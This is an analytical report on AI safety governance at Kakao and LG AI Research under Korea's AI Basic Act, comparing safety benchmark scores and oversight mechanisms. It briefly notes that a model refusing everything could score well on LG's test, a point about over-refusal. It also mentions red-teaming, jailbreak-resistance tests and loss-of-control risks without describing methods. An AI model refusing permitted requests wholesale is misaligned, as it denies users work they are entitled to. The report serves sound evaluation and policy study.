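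In a larger survey of 3,612 datasets and their sources, the agent cleared only 605 of the 2,852 datasets whose own licences seemed to allow commercial use, or 21 per cent. The other 2,247 are not necessarily illegal to use. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that countries still disagree about whether developers may train on copyrighted material, and the agent's rule of taking the worst score in the whole tree is deliberately cautious. Many more datasets would pass if a court accepted training on web pages as fair use.

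*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), a study from outside LG, supports their basic point about labels. It found that 74.2 per cent of permissively licensed applications on the code-sharing site GitHub included the full licence text and required notices, compared with 2.3 per cent of datasets and 3.2 per cent of models on Hugging Face. LG AI Research is therefore right not to rely on the label, but it has not published how many datasets it removed from EXAONE's training as a result.

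### K-AUT and KGC-SAFETY

A lawful dataset can still produce a model that encourages self-harm. For the behaviour of its models, LG AI Research drew up a list of 226 risks in 2025, the Korea-Augmented Universal Taxonomy (K-AUT), because it thought existing lists too Western. The list has four groups:

- Universal Human Values (55 risks), such as incitement to violence and violations of privacy, judged by international human rights documents
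- Social Safety (75), such as misinformation and help with crime, judged by research, expert guidelines and national laws
- Korean Sensitivity (60), such as distorted history and relations with North Korea, judged by the constitution, Korean statutes and established scholarship
- Future Risk (36), such as loss of control over AI and ways around its safeguards, judged by forecasts and by the ethical principles of international bodies

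The Korean group is the most original part. One of its risks, which a developer in California might well not think to test, is discrimination against people who have fled North Korea. In a sample question, a user asserts that these people were never South Korean citizens and asks how the law should treat them differently. A model fails if it accepts the premise, because they are citizens with equal rights under the constitution.

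A drawback of relying on Korean statutes is that they include the National Security Act, which human rights groups have long criticised for restricting speech about North Korea. An answer could therefore meet the standards behind the first group but fail those behind the third.

LG AI Research's benchmark, KGC-SAFETY, has ten test items for each risk, 2,260 in total. Of each ten, four are plain questions, two are adversarial, two are conversations over several turns and two test other languages. LG AI Research also wrote five criteria for each risk, and an answer that breaks any one of them fails. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini receives the question, the answer and the criteria, and grades the answer as a pass or a fail. A model's score is the percentage of items it passes.

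LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026) compares five models, all in reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before it answers:

| Risk group | K-EXAONE | gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | EXAONE 4.0 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human values | 97.5 | 94.6 | 76.0 | 71.1 | 63.6 |
| Social safety | 96.9 | 96.9 | 77.5 | 70.1 | 57.2 |
| Korean sensitivity | 94.3 | 86.3 | 71.0 | 63.5 | 60.7 |
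| Future risk | 95.0 | 90.3 | 62.5 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| Total | 96.1 | 92.5 | 73.0 | 66.2 | 58.0 |

K-EXAONE's first place is less impressive than it looks, because LG AI Research created the list of risks, the test and the safety training. Internal and external red teams attacked its models on each risk in K-AUT, and the institute trained EXAONE on the weaknesses they found. It then tested K-EXAONE on the same 226 risks. This is a sensible way to improve a model, and the test items may well have been new to it. But OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not have the list to train on, so the comparison favours LG. The institute's Accountability Report nevertheless puts the benchmark under the heading "Independent Validation", while the institute's own summary, *[LG Accountability Report on AI Ethics EP.2] Proving Safety, Ensuring Trust*, more accurately calls it "in-house".

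LG's EXAONE 4.0, in the last column of the table, had the lowest total and failed about 950 of the 2,260 items. This result is harder to dismiss, since a home advantage should have helped EXAONE 4.0 too. Even on Korean sensitivities, it did worse than both Chinese models. With reasoning switched off, its total fell to 45.6.

EXAONE 4.0, the widely downloaded model of July 2025, failed two in five questions on KGC-SAFETY, LG AI Research's own safety test. It presumably went through the AI Ethical Impact Assessment, which had covered all of the institute's projects since 2024. The institute may not have had KGC-SAFETY ready by then, in which case it could not have known the score before release. Still, a team can complete most of its mitigation measures and release a model that does poorly on the institute's safety test.

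To its credit, LG AI Research published the score in the technical report. But it left EXAONE 4.0 out of the equivalent chart in the Accountability Report, with a note that the chart compares leading open-weight models "of comparable scale". EXAONE 4.0 is much smaller than K-EXAONE, but the chart includes gpt-oss-120b, which has half as many parameters as K-EXAONE, and DeepSeek-V3.2, which has nearly three times as many. The Accountability Report celebrates EXAONE 4.0's downloads but omits its safety test result.

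### Tests that LG did not write

LG AI Research's technical report also includes results on WildJailbreak, a public test of whether a model withstands harmful prompts. K-EXAONE scored 89.9, well behind OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 98.2 but ahead of the two Chinese models. EXAONE 4.0 was last again, with 62.8. The improvement from EXAONE 4.0 to K-EXAONE is therefore probably real, but K-EXAONE loses its lead over gpt-oss-120b on a test LG did not develop.

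Outside researchers have found mixed results for older EXAONE models. EXAONE 3.5 narrowly came first among four models on the Korean dataset AssurAI, and Lim and colleagues found it among the more consistent at refusing harmful requests in role-play and across several sessions. EXAONE models did less well in *SafeRBench* (2025), a test of 19 reasoning models. One with 32 billion parameters scored 39.54 out of 100 for overall safety and one with 7.8 billion scored 35.34, while a DeepSeek-R1 model with only 1.5 billion scored 33.75. The two EXAONE sizes match those of EXAONE Deep, the reasoning model of March 2025.

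The most useful outside test for K-EXAONE is *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), from the American data company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute. Its 1,235 tasks cover weapons, political violence, crime and leaks of sensitive information. The researchers wrote 496 of them and adapted the other 739 from an earlier benchmark, FORTRESS. They varied the language and the setting separately, so a request about an American military site, for example, also exists in Korean and with a Korean site in its place. They weight harmful details by severity, whereas KGC-SAFETY counts every failure equally. A model that refused everything would be useless but would probably do very well on KGC-SAFETY. To catch models that refuse too much, *ROK-FORTRESS* pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on a similar subject.

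On the model card for the successor model, LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B*, the institute published its own results on both tests:

| Model | KGC-SAFETY | ROK-FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | 99.8 | 89.5 |
| K-EXAONE | 96.1 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3.5 | 92.0 | 86.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82.8 | 47.6 |

Lee and colleagues give higher scores to more harmful answers. LG AI Research must have converted their scale so that higher is safer, so the two columns can be compared only by ranking. K-EXAONE beats Qwen3.5 and GLM-5.1 on K-AUT, LG's test, but loses to both on the other test, by a wide margin to Qwen3.5. Its score of 96.1 is therefore good evidence of how it handles the risks K-AUT covers, but much weaker evidence of how it handles a determined request for dangerous information.

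K-EXAONE 2.0's large improvement on ROK-FORTRESS is stronger evidence of progress than its 99.8 on KGC-SAFETY, where it failed only about five items and later models have almost no room to improve. The model card does not include how often the model refused harmless requests, so part of the gain could come from extra caution. In its press release on the model, LG AI Research gave only the average of the two scores, 94.6.

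## The AI Basic Act and outside checks

LG AI Research published its safety scores and Kakao made chief executives sign checklists, though no AI law required either. Since 22 January 2026, the AI Basic Act has required some work of this kind. It applies to "AI business operators", which DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* divides into developers and companies that use AI in their products or services. Kakao is both, since it trains Kanana and plans to offer EXAONE through KakaoTalk. LG AI Research is mostly a developer.

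### Telling users and labelling output

Article 31 of the Act requires companies to tell users in advance that a service uses generative or high-impact AI, and to label what generative AI produces (FPF, *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table*, 2025). The enforcement decree, which contains the government's detailed rules, allows labels that only software can read, as long as the company also tells the user in words or sound. For realistic fakes, people must be able to notice the label themselves.

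박 reported that when the Act took effect, Kakao gave its staff a transparency guideline that emphasised advance notice and labelling. In September 2026 Kakao also added SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind, to a Kanana template that turns photos exchanged on KakaoTalk into AI videos. A platform can use a detector to find the watermark and help trace a clip, but people who receive the video cannot see it.

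People mostly send each other photos of real people, so this feature is close to the case the government wrote its stricter rule for. The watermark alone would not satisfy that rule, because it cannot replace a visible notice. Kakao may well show such a notice too, since its guideline covers labelling.

LG AI Research has less to do here, because the company that builds a chatbot on EXAONE has to inform the chatbot's users. A bill that the opposition politician Ahn Cheol-soo introduced in July 2026 would change this. Developers would have to add machine-readable marks and service companies would have to add visible ones, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). That division suits Kakao's videos better than open-weight models, because anyone with a model's weights can try to remove the mark.

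### The compute threshold

Article 32 is the part of the Act closest to what AI companies usually mean by safety. A developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, monitor safety incidents and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The duty applies only to systems trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations (a chip's elementary calculations), a threshold set by the decree. The system must also meet the decree's conditions about how advanced and how risky it is.

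K-EXAONE is nowhere near it. A standard estimate of training compute is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters at work on each token (a word or piece of a word) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process a token, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the model afterwards.

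K-EXAONE has 236 billion parameters, but it is split into many small "expert" networks and uses only about 23 billion parameters for any one token. LG AI Research trained it on 11 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (23 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (11 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 1.52 × 10<sup>24</sup>

The institute's own figure is also 1.52 × 10<sup>24</sup>, about 1.5 per cent of the threshold. Wrongly counting all 236 billion parameters would still give only 1.56 × 10<sup>25</sup>, less than a sixth of the threshold. Both figures leave out the later training that teaches a model to reason and follow instructions, but that training would have to raise the total to roughly 66 times the institute's figure to reach the threshold.

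The larger K-EXAONE 2.0 is almost certainly below the threshold too. It uses 37 billion parameters per token, so to reach it LG AI Research would have had to train the model on about 450 trillion tokens, roughly 40 times as many as the first K-EXAONE. EXAONE 4.0, which failed two in five questions on LG's own safety test, would have needed about 520 trillion. Article 32 would not have applied to EXAONE 4.0's release even if the Act had been in force.

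There is a reasonable case for a high threshold, because the worst dangers, such as serious help with a biological weapon, are more likely to come from the most capable models. Compute is a rough guide to capability, and a regulator can check it before anyone tests the model. But it is a poor guide to the harm a service can do. A small model that reads private messages for millions of people can do a lot of damage, and Article 32 does not cover it. The American think tank ITIF criticized "blunt regulatory triggers" in *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), mainly out of concern for innovation. The threshold is blunt, but its effect on Kakao and LG AI Research is to leave model safety voluntary.

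### High-impact AI

The duties for high-impact AI depend on what a system is used for and are more likely to affect both groups. The Act lists areas such as health care, energy, hiring, loan decisions and transport. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, also includes the assessment of school pupils and decisions by public bodies that affect the public. The government can add areas by decree.

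A company must first work out whether its system belongs in the category, and it can ask the ministry to confirm. If the system qualifies, the company needs a risk management plan, a way to explain results, measures to protect users, human oversight and records of all this. The law firm Baker Botts describes these as written programmes that an outsider can audit. The Act also asks companies to try to assess the system's impact on basic rights, but does not require an assessment.

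KakaoTalk's assistant would not obviously count as high-impact under the Act, but KakaoBank's credit models and some Kakao Healthcare and Kakao Mobility products could. The group's seven-item checklist would be weak evidence of compliance for any of them. KakaoBank grades its models by risk and has a governance officer approve the riskiest, which is much closer to what the Act requires.

LG AI Research is better prepared on paper. It began its project assessments in 2024, before the Act took effect, and they already list risks in writing, with named owners and deadlines. It has also linked the assessments to its project management system, so a team cannot move to the next stage without completing one. The system checks that the assessment is complete, but not whether the risks are acceptable.

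The institute planned to rebuild the assessment around levels of risk from 2026, citing Korea's AI Basic Act and the EU AI Act. A risk-based version could examine a drug-review system closely without putting a harmless research tool through the same scrutiny. It could also let the institute do less assessment overall by classifying most of its work as low-risk.

Responsibility is hard to assign when one company trains a model and another uses it. Baker Botts notes that the company using the system may count as having met its duties if the developer has already taken the corresponding required measures and the company does not substantially change what the system does. A customer of LG AI Research could therefore rely on LG's paperwork. But a customer who retrains EXAONE for a new purpose probably could not, and retraining is a large part of the appeal of an open-weight model.

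Another problem is whom the law protects. Park (2026), in the law review article *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, argues that the science ministry used its rulemaking to turn a law meant to protect people affected by AI into one that protects "users", including businesses that deploy it. For example, the food and drug ministry uses EXAONE in its drug-review system. On Park's reading, the "user" is the food and drug ministry, while a patient who later takes the drug is only an affected person. Park's study received funding from the science ministry, which makes its criticism of that ministry a little more credible.

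### Fines and the grace period

The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $21,000). IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* lists three breaches that can lead to a fine: failing to notify users about AI, failing to appoint a domestic representative (a duty for foreign companies), and disobeying a ministry order to stop or correct something. A company that neglects its duties for high-impact AI therefore risks a fine only if the ministry notices and the company then disobeys its order.

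Kakao hopes to earn about 1 trillion won a year from AI by 2030. The maximum fine is 0.003 per cent of that. An order to stop a service or bad publicity would do far more harm, so the fine is probably not the main reason either company would comply.

No fines apply until January 2027 at the earliest. In November 2025 MSIT, the science ministry, announced a grace period of at least one year, during which it would help companies meet their obligations. Kakao and LG AI Research have therefore spent the Act's first year under legal duties with almost no penalties, which is not very different from self-governance.

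### What companies and their critics asked for

LG AI Research took part in several hearings and government meetings in 2025, including two public hearings on AI industry legislation. Its clearest published request was for explicit rules on whether developers may train on Korea's national examinations and professional licensing tests, which are already public, while respecting their creators' rights. Such rules would help LG, which competes on Korean professional knowledge, but also its Korean rivals. One of the amendment bills of summer 2026 includes a broader principle, that developers may train on non-personal data.

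LG AI Research says it designed the assessments in response to "growing global regulatory expectations", but it also describes them as a driver of voluntary governance and not purely a compliance exercise. These accounts can both be true, because a company that expects a law has good reason to start early. It can show the regulator a working system and hope that the rules come to resemble it. The hope of influencing the rules is an inference, and the institute does not state it.

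Kakao's motives must also largely be inferred. It published its charter eight years before the Act took effect, so the charter was not simply an effort to comply. Compliance may explain the transparency guideline, which Kakao issued to coincide with the law.

Trade associations were more specific about the decree. CCIA (2025), a technology industry group in Washington, asked the ministry to separate the duties of developers from those of deployers, and to define a user as the final recipient of the product. The software association BSA (2025) wanted more detailed guidance so that companies could comply predictably. These groups speak for their own members, so their submissions are weak evidence of what Kakao or LG wanted. But Park shares CCIA's first complaint, and a company selling models to other companies would have an obvious interest in separating developers' duties from deployers'.

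In January 2026 the lawyers' association Minbyun and other civil society groups objected that the Act banned no uses of AI and did little for people affected by automated decisions. A report by the Korean digital rights group Jinbonet, published through APC (2025), found that public institutions were adopting chatbots, security monitoring and automated administration without integrated management or clear guidelines. If an institution has no rules of its own, the developer's voluntary rules may be the only ones that apply.

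The companies' best reply is that a statute could never contain the detail of LG's 226 risks, and that Kakao and LG AI Research both had review procedures in place before the Act took effect. This is true and a good reason to let companies write the tests, but a much worse reason to let them decide in private whether they have passed. The Act does little to prevent this. Article 28 allows organisations to set up their own AI ethics committees and requires such a committee to include someone from outside. LG AI Research's committee consists of its own executives, so it would not currently qualify. Kakao has outside advisers, but they advise the committee without voting on it.

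### A law already under revision

The ministry set up a study group of about 50 people in late March 2026, two months after the Act took effect, with separate panels for academics, industry and civil society. Since September, a smaller working group has been turning the study group's ideas into draft articles, according to *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다* (이, 2026). The group is also looking at AI agents, and it may write two versions of an article where the panels disagree sharply. The ministry aimed to move ahead with changes in the last quarter of 2026.

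Members of the National Assembly introduced nine bills to amend the act between 22 June and 3 August, 안 reported. One would require companies to set limits on an AI agent's permissions in advance, roughly as Kakao has promised to do under version 2.0 of its safety initiative. Another would let the state designate and manage high-risk models, and could cover models below the compute threshold. A third would exempt simple edits, such as colour correction, from labelling.

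On 6 November the presidential AI strategy committee decided that ministries should amend the Act and other existing laws before proposing new ones, and should clarify companies' current duties instead of adding to them, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. The committee allowed for quick legislation where misuse of AI threatens lives or basic rights and existing law is inadequate. Kakao and LG AI Research can therefore expect the law to become more precise, but probably not much stricter.

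Some of the officials in charge came from the AI industry. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, led LG AI Research until 2025. His ministry now enforces the Act and runs the model competition in which LG is competing. Ha Jung-woo, who chaired the November meeting, came from Naver. Appointing people who have built large models makes sense for good reasons, and none of this shows that the ministry has favoured LG. But the officials' backgrounds make checks from outside both the companies and the ministry more valuable.

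### The AI Safety Institute

The most promising outside check is the Korean AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024 inside a government research institute. Article 12 of the Act now gives it a legal basis. 박 reported that Kakao has an agreement with the Safety Institute and that the two jointly evaluate AI services and technology. Kakao says the purpose is to make its test results more credible. Publishing a joint result would do that, but the agreement alone gives KakaoTalk users no information about the assistant in their chats.

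LG AI Research has joined the institute's consortium and presented its practices at the institute's Seoul forum. It also ran K-EXAONE on *ROK-FORTRESS*, the test that the institute built with Scale AI, and published an unflattering score of 60.9. This is the better model for an outside check because someone else writes the questions and the company publishes even embarrassing results, though LG still ran the test itself.

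The institute cannot block a release, and it needs the companies' cooperation to see anything that isn't public. Its head, Kim Myung-joo, appears in the photograph of the group that drafted Kakao's new ethics standards. Expert advice probably improved the standards, but if the institute later faults a Kakao service that met them, Kim will partly be criticising his own work.

### A course, a certificate and a ranking

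LG AI Research has worked with UNESCO since 2023 on a free online course in AI ethics. The partners chose ten experts from more than 450 applicants to lead its ten modules, and collected over 120 practical cases from 37 countries. LG planned to release the course in the first half of 2026. The international advisers sensibly asked for real problems instead of lists of principles. The course may do a lot of good, but it is not oversight. UNESCO does not inspect EXAONE, and the project presents LG's assessments and data-tracing agent as examples for others to follow.

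In September 2025 LG ThinQ ON, a hub from LG Electronics that controls household appliances, became the first AI product to receive ethics certification from IEEE, an international engineering association that also writes technical standards. LG AI Research, which had qualified as an assessor a year earlier, assessed the hub on accountability, privacy, transparency and algorithmic bias. Both the assessor and the manufacturer are part of LG Group.

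IEEE's standards body then verified the assessment in three stages, so LG was not the only judge of its own product. But the assessor gathers the evidence and writes the first judgement, and a reviewer who starts from that file is less likely to notice what is missing from it. An assessor from outside the group would have cost LG little and made the certificate worth much more. LG AI Research goes too far when it presents the result as proof that the product's ethical risks are "blocked in advance". Some of the evidence it lists is modest, such as a user manual that explains the product's abilities and limits, and only plans for handling regional differences. The certificate also covers a home hub, not the EXAONE models.

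Ranking Digital Rights, a research programme, scores Kakao and other big digital platforms on governance, freedom of expression and privacy. Kakao does not choose the questions or assess itself. Some of the questions cover algorithms, so the scores bear directly on the promises in Kakao's charter. However, the programme scores only what companies publish. Kakao can earn credit for a clear policy on algorithms even if the policy has never changed a product, and a good score would not show how often a safety review stopped a launch.

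### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen organisations signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists two Korean companies, Naver and Samsung Electronics. Kakao and LG AI Research are not listed, but they joined the Seoul AI Business Pledge, a looser declaration from the same summit on responsible development, innovation and shared benefits.

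The difference matters because the frontier commitments address a question that both organisations' published rules leave open, namely when a risk is too severe to accept. Signatories promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, to explain what they would do if a model reached one, and in the extreme case not to develop or deploy the model. They also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

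Kakao and LG AI Research have a fair excuse, because the commitments cover models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and neither had such a model in 2024. The excuse is weaker now for LG AI Research, which describes K-EXAONE 2.0 as a "frontier-scale" model. By its own published results, the model still trails the best open-weight competitors in most subjects, so it would fall outside the definition on a strict reading. But a developer can set a stopping rule before it strictly needs one, and agreeing on such a rule is easier before a finished model is ready for release.

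Naver, whose models were no closer to the frontier, published its AI Safety Framework in June 2024. It covers loss of control and misuse. Naver commits to evaluating its most advanced systems every three months, or sooner if their capability grows sixfold, and to holding back a system that is too risky until safeguards reduce the risk. Kakao ASI covers a wider range of everyday harms and describes more clearly who reviews and who approves a product, while Naver's framework is better on when to test again and when to hold a system back. But the triggers in Naver's framework mostly determine when to test, and Naver gives no precise test result that would force it to stop.
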